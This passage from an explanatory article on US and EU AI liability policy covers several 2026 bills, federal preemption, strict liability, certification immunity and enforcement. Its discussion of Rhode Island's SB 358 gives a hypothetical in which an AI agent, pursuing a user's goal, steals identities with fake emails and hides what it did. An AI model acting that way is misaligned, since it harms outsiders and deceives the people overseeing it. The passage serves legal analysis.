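The AI LEAD Act is much broader. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that the Act would stop developers from using contracts to take away the rights of deployers, the people and businesses that use an AI product. If a developer were insolvent or beyond the reach of the court, a deployer might have to pay in its place. That would partly solve the problem of judgment-proof developers, which cannot pay the damages they owe, and give customers a reason to avoid them. But this liability could also ruin a small clinic that had used a bankrupt company's software with reasonable care.

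Support for liability does not follow party lines. The Hawley–Murphy bill comes from a Republican and a Democrat, and *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that it would add both criminal and civil liability. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported that Senator Josh Hawley's wish for new AI regulation put him at odds with much of his party and the White House. Two weeks later, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reported that the Trump administration had embraced liability as a way to enforce AI safety. The CLAIM Act comes from Lori Trahan, a House Democrat who also co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

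### Attempts to override state law

The administration has tried to weaken state AI laws without Congress. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court. He also cut off some broadband funding to states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement that federal law overrides state laws like Colorado's where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to do this. These measures target AI statutes and do not directly affect negligence suits.

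Congress can preempt state AI laws. In June 2026 Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte published a draft that would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. According to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*, it would still have allowed common-law claims such as negligence. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because its preemption was so sweeping.

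The FRONTIER Act, which the two introduced in July, would block less state law. States could not impose new duties on developers covering publication of information about catastrophic risks, outside auditing or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois bill as targets. States could still enforce laws that apply to everyone and laws that protect minors, so suits like the Raine family's could continue.

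In exchange, the federal government would get much stronger powers than the states have now. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation for each day it continued. A developer that operated for 100 days without a required safety plan could owe $100 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53 if a court counted the lapse as one violation. The US attorney general and state attorneys general who opted in could sue.

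*The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), a bill, would also let the secretary of commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, using a provisional order that could last up to 45 days. Until the secretary made the order final, courts could hear only constitutional challenges to it. A judge would have to enforce it without requiring the proof of irreparable harm that private plaintiffs need for a preliminary injunction. But no other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on the same grounds. This limit might prevent another improvised use of export controls like the one against Anthropic in June.

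The largest developers would have to hire a licensed outside verifier to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Weil expects courts to avoid that question in negligence cases. A verifier whose careless assessment contributed to a catastrophe would owe the victims nothing. Victims could sue it only for death or serious injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. Few firms might take the work without some protection, since one catastrophe could bankrupt them, but this much protection leaves a verifier with little to fear from victims if it does the work badly.

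In November Trahan proposed letting states keep laws that are more protective than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast asks who would decide which laws qualify. A California rule with a shorter reporting deadline but a lower penalty, for example, might be hard to classify.

A separate Senate draft would impose a duty of care on developers, let the federal government block releases, and preempt state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which cites Reuters. Senators had not published the text by mid-September. A federal duty of care would help injured people only if the final bill let them sue over a breach. If the bill left enforcement to officials and displaced state negligence law, injured people could have fewer rights than they do now.

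### Can judges and states be consistent?

Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, argued in AI Frontiers that judges and state legislatures are poorly equipped to set AI policy. Safety practices are still changing, and judges without technical training could shape the industry in unintended ways. State attorneys general may lack the expertise to apply their own laws, and auditors are scarce. Because developers sell the same model everywhere, they might have to satisfy dozens of vague standards, and small companies may not be able to afford the lawyers that large ones can. Frazier also fears "accountability theatre", in which companies produce paperwork instead of safer models. He wants Congress to prevent a patchwork of standards, though he thinks suits like Megan Garcia's are justified.

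Weil replies that this objection applies more to detailed regulation than to liability. The elements of negligence are much the same in every state. Strict liability doesn't prescribe precautions that could differ between states, so a developer has the same incentive everywhere to make its model safe enough. Weil also thinks officials' limited expertise is a reason to prefer liability, because liability leaves the choice of precautions to the companies, which know more.

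Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358 shows what he has in mind. A user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent steals people's identities with fake emails and hides what it has done. The user is innocent, and the victims may be unable to name a precaution that the developer should have taken. Under the bill, they would have to prove that

1. the agent's conduct would be a civil wrong if a human had done it, and
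2. neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended this or could reasonably have foreseen it.

The developer would then have to pay. Some wrongs, such as fraud, depend on what the wrongdoer intended. If a jury would infer intent from the same conduct by a human, the bill would presume the AI had it too, unless the developer disproved it. Only people who were not using the system could sue, so the bill would not have helped Adam Raine's parents. Weil focuses on outsiders because, unlike dissatisfied users, they cannot put pressure on a developer by switching to a competitor.

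Weil's answer, strict liability, addresses differences in the legal standard better than differences in verdicts. Juries disagreed about whether Roundup had caused cancer, and strict liability would not have removed that disagreement. States could also define the covered models differently. Federal liability rules would reduce this problem, and Weil accepts that there is a case for them. Frazier's remedy has a worse problem, because if Congress blocks state rules without writing its own, nobody will set any.

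Private enforcement is most useful where officials may not act. Texas left its biometric law unused for 13 years while people in Illinois were suing under their own state's law. But private lawyers tend to look for violations that are easy to count, and a developer's failure to publish a safety plan does not by itself injure anyone. Having only officials enforce such duties avoids speculative suits and makes it easier to keep dangerous test results secret. But officials may not enforce them at all if the company has friends in the attorney general's office or the state is short of lawyers.

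### Immunity for certified developers

A legislature can also limit lawsuits against developers that agree to safety certification. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that governments license several private bodies to set and check safety standards. A developer that volunteered for certification would have to meet a higher standard of care. In return, people harmed by customers' misuse of its models could not sue it in tort. California's SB 813, which stalled in committee in 2025, proposed a similar exchange.

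Ball thinks a single government regulator would adapt too slowly, while competing private bodies could try different methods. These bodies would examine the whole company, because models now change almost weekly. Companies that joined the scheme would be protected from some lawsuits, but not from claims under consumer-protection or civil rights law, so the eight states' cases against OpenAI over misleading safety claims could still go ahead. But if OpenAI joined, the woman whose former boyfriend used ChatGPT to harass her might lose her claim for damages.

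Developers might choose the most lenient certifier. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this, but the FAA's reliance on Boeing's employees shows that delegated safety checks can fail badly even under government supervision. Schwartzstein and Shleifer's model also suggests that it is generally better to reduce the damages a certified company owes than to eliminate them.

Immunity is also worth no more to a developer than the lawsuits it prevents would cost. The developer in the earlier hospital example expected to pay only $2 million in damages, so it would not spend $4 million on tests and repairs to gain immunity. Voluntary certification will therefore attract developers only if they face a serious threat of lawsuits.

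### Connecting safety rules to damages

Ramakrishnan proposes increasing damages when a developer skipped outside evaluation, a penalty instead of Ball's reward. Its advantage is that a court can easily find out whether a developer hired competent outsiders. But Frazier's worries about scarce auditors and paperwork apply here, since a developer might hire a weak evaluator just to avoid the extra damages. The FRONTIER Act could also block a state from adopting the idea, because a court might treat the extra damages as a new duty about outside auditing.

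Courts already treat the breach of a safety rule as evidence of negligence, which lets private plaintiffs benefit from an agency's expertise. This also answers part of Frazier's objection, because every jury applies the same rule. But the rule must be meant to prevent the kind of injury that occurred. A family suing over a suicide could rely on SB 243, which requires a plan for suicidal users, but would have trouble using SB 53, which is about much larger disasters.

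Only officials can fine a company under the AI Act, but an injured person may be able to use a breach of the Act to win damages. Under the Product Liability Directive, courts presume that a product is defective if it breaks a relevant safety rule. For now, injured people will have few rules to cite because the EU's more important requirements for high-risk systems have yet to take effect, according to Axios.
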